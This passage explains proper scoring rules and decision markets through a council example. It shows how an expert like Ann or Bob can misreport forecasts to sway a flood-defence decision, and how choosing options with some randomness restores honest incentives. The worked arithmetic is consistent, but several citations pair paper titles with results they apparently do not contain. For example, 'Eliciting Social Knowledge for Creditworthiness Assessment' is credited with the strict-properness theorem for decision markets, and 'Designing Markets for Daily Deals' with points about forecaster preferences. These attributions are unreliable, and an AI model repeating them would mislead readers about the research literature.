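Her report affects only the last term, so she does best by setting r equal to p. A misreport of size d costs her kd² on average. A payment scheme that makes honest reporting strictly best is a *strictly proper scoring rule*, and this one is the quadratic score.

Ann gains 0.2 by reporting 0.7 instead of 0.6. Here d is 0.1, so the lie raises her expected penalty by 0.01k, which deters her only if k is above 20. At k = 20, an honest report of 0.6 would bring a penalty of 3.2 if the river floods and 7.2 if it does not, although the project itself earns or loses only 1. The council could pay her a fixed fee to offset the expected penalty, but she would still face a much larger gamble than the project.

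Even k = 20 would not always be enough. If Bob says 0.39, Ann needs to say only 0.61 to get the project through. She still gains 0.2 from the lie but now loses only 0.0001k, so k would have to be above 2,000. No value of k works in every case, because the decision changes abruptly at the threshold and Ann loses very little by telling a small lie. The council could make the decision less abrupt, for example by approving the project with a probability equal to the average report. Ann would then gain only 0.1d by raising her report by d, and she would exaggerate by 0.05/k. With k = 1 she would say 0.65, which is a small lie, but the council would be deciding by lottery.

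Scoring rules also assume that a payment is worth the same to a member whatever happens. If Bob lives by the river, he may need money more after a flood. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, considers rules that pay in chances of winning a fixed prize, and derives

reported odds = true odds × (value of the prize if the event occurs / its value if it does not).

Suppose Bob gives a flood a probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. If the prize is worth twice as much to him in a flood, he reports odds of 1 to 2, or a probability of one third. Under rules that pay in money, such as the quadratic score, he must also be neutral towards risk to report his true probability.

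Tsakas proposes a test for such distortions. Suppose a Democrat has given a probability that the Democratic candidate will win an election. The experimenter then offers a choice between two coin tosses. In the first, either the Democrat wins a prize and the experimenter donates to the candidate's campaign, or neither happens. In the second, exactly one of the two happens. Because the donation makes victory a little more likely, a person who values the prize more after a victory chooses the first toss. The same person has also overstated the chance of victory. A person who chooses the second toss has understated it.

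The test shows the direction of the error but not its size. It would not detect Ann's exaggeration if money is worth the same to her in every state, because she would be indifferent between the tosses. She exaggerates to change what the council does, not because she values the payment differently after a flood.

### When only the chosen option can be checked

The pump business was a convenient case because the council can see whether the river floods, whatever it decides. Usually a group learns only how the option it chose turned out. Suppose nobody can tell whether a rejected project would have succeeded, and the council pays Ann a reward of k minus the quadratic penalty if the project goes ahead. If she honestly says 0.6, the council rejects the project and she gets nothing. If she says 0.7, she expects 0.2 from the project and another 0.75k from the reward, so a larger k now makes lying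 more attractive. With penalties and no reward, she might try to stop a project she believes in so that nobody scores her forecast.

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues study this problem for *decision markets*, in which experts predict the effect of each possible action and a decision-maker then chooses one. Payments can distort an expert's forecasts even if the expert does not care which action the decision-maker chooses. Suppose an expert thinks a barrier has a 60% chance of keeping the town dry and sandbags have a 10% chance. The council chooses the option with the higher forecast and charges the expert a quadratic penalty, with k = 100, on that forecast alone.

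| | Forecast for barrier | Forecast for sandbags | Council chooses | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.60 | 0.10 | Barrier | 100 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 24 |
| False | 0.05 | 0.10 | Sandbags | 100 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 |

The expert prefers sandbags because their failure is easier to predict. The forecast for sandbags is honest, and nobody will check the forecast for the barrier. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) reports that choosing the option with the highest forecast can give experts bad incentives whatever scoring rule the decision-maker uses.

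The standard remedy is for the council to choose at random, giving every option some chance. Suppose it chooses the option with the higher forecast 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time, and divides each penalty by the probability of choosing that option. The probabilities then cancel, and the expert's expected penalty is the sum of the expected penalties for both forecasts, as if the council were going to try both options. An honest expert's expected penalty is 24 + 9 = 33. The false forecast for the barrier adds 100 × 0.55² = 30.25, so the expert no longer gains by lying. According to *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market is strictly proper if and only if every option has a positive probability.

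The council must therefore be prepared to use sandbags one time in a hundred, although it thinks they will probably fail, and the experts must believe that it would. A smaller probability makes this mistake rarer but the payments more extreme. At 1%, an honest expert owes 8,100 if the council happens to choose sandbags and they keep the town dry. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that small probabilities also expose the decision-maker to large worst-case losses. It proposes using other forecasters' reports in place of results that nobody can observe.

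*Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* offers another way to avoid lotteries. If experts report without seeing each other's forecasts, none of them knows which option will win. Their uncertainty about one another can replace the council's lottery, so the council can choose the best option. But this result assumes, among other conditions, that the experts have a common prior. It therefore does not cover people like Ann and Bob, who would still disagree even if they knew all of each other's evidence.

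A council that only needs to know which option is best can ask experts for a recommendation instead of forecasts. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, covers both. For example, if an expert doesn't otherwise care which option is chosen, a share in the project's success gives them a reason to recommend the one most likely to succeed.

*Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) observes that most of this work assumes forecasters have no preferences about what the decision-maker chooses, but members of a group nearly always do. If the council went ahead with its project 99% of the time when the average report was at least 0.5, and 1% of the time otherwise, it could score Ann's forecast properly even though it would never see how rejected projects turn out. But reporting 0.7 would still raise the chance of the project she wants by 98 percentage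 points, which is worth 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.196 to her. The council would need a k above 19.6 to keep her honest, almost as high as before.
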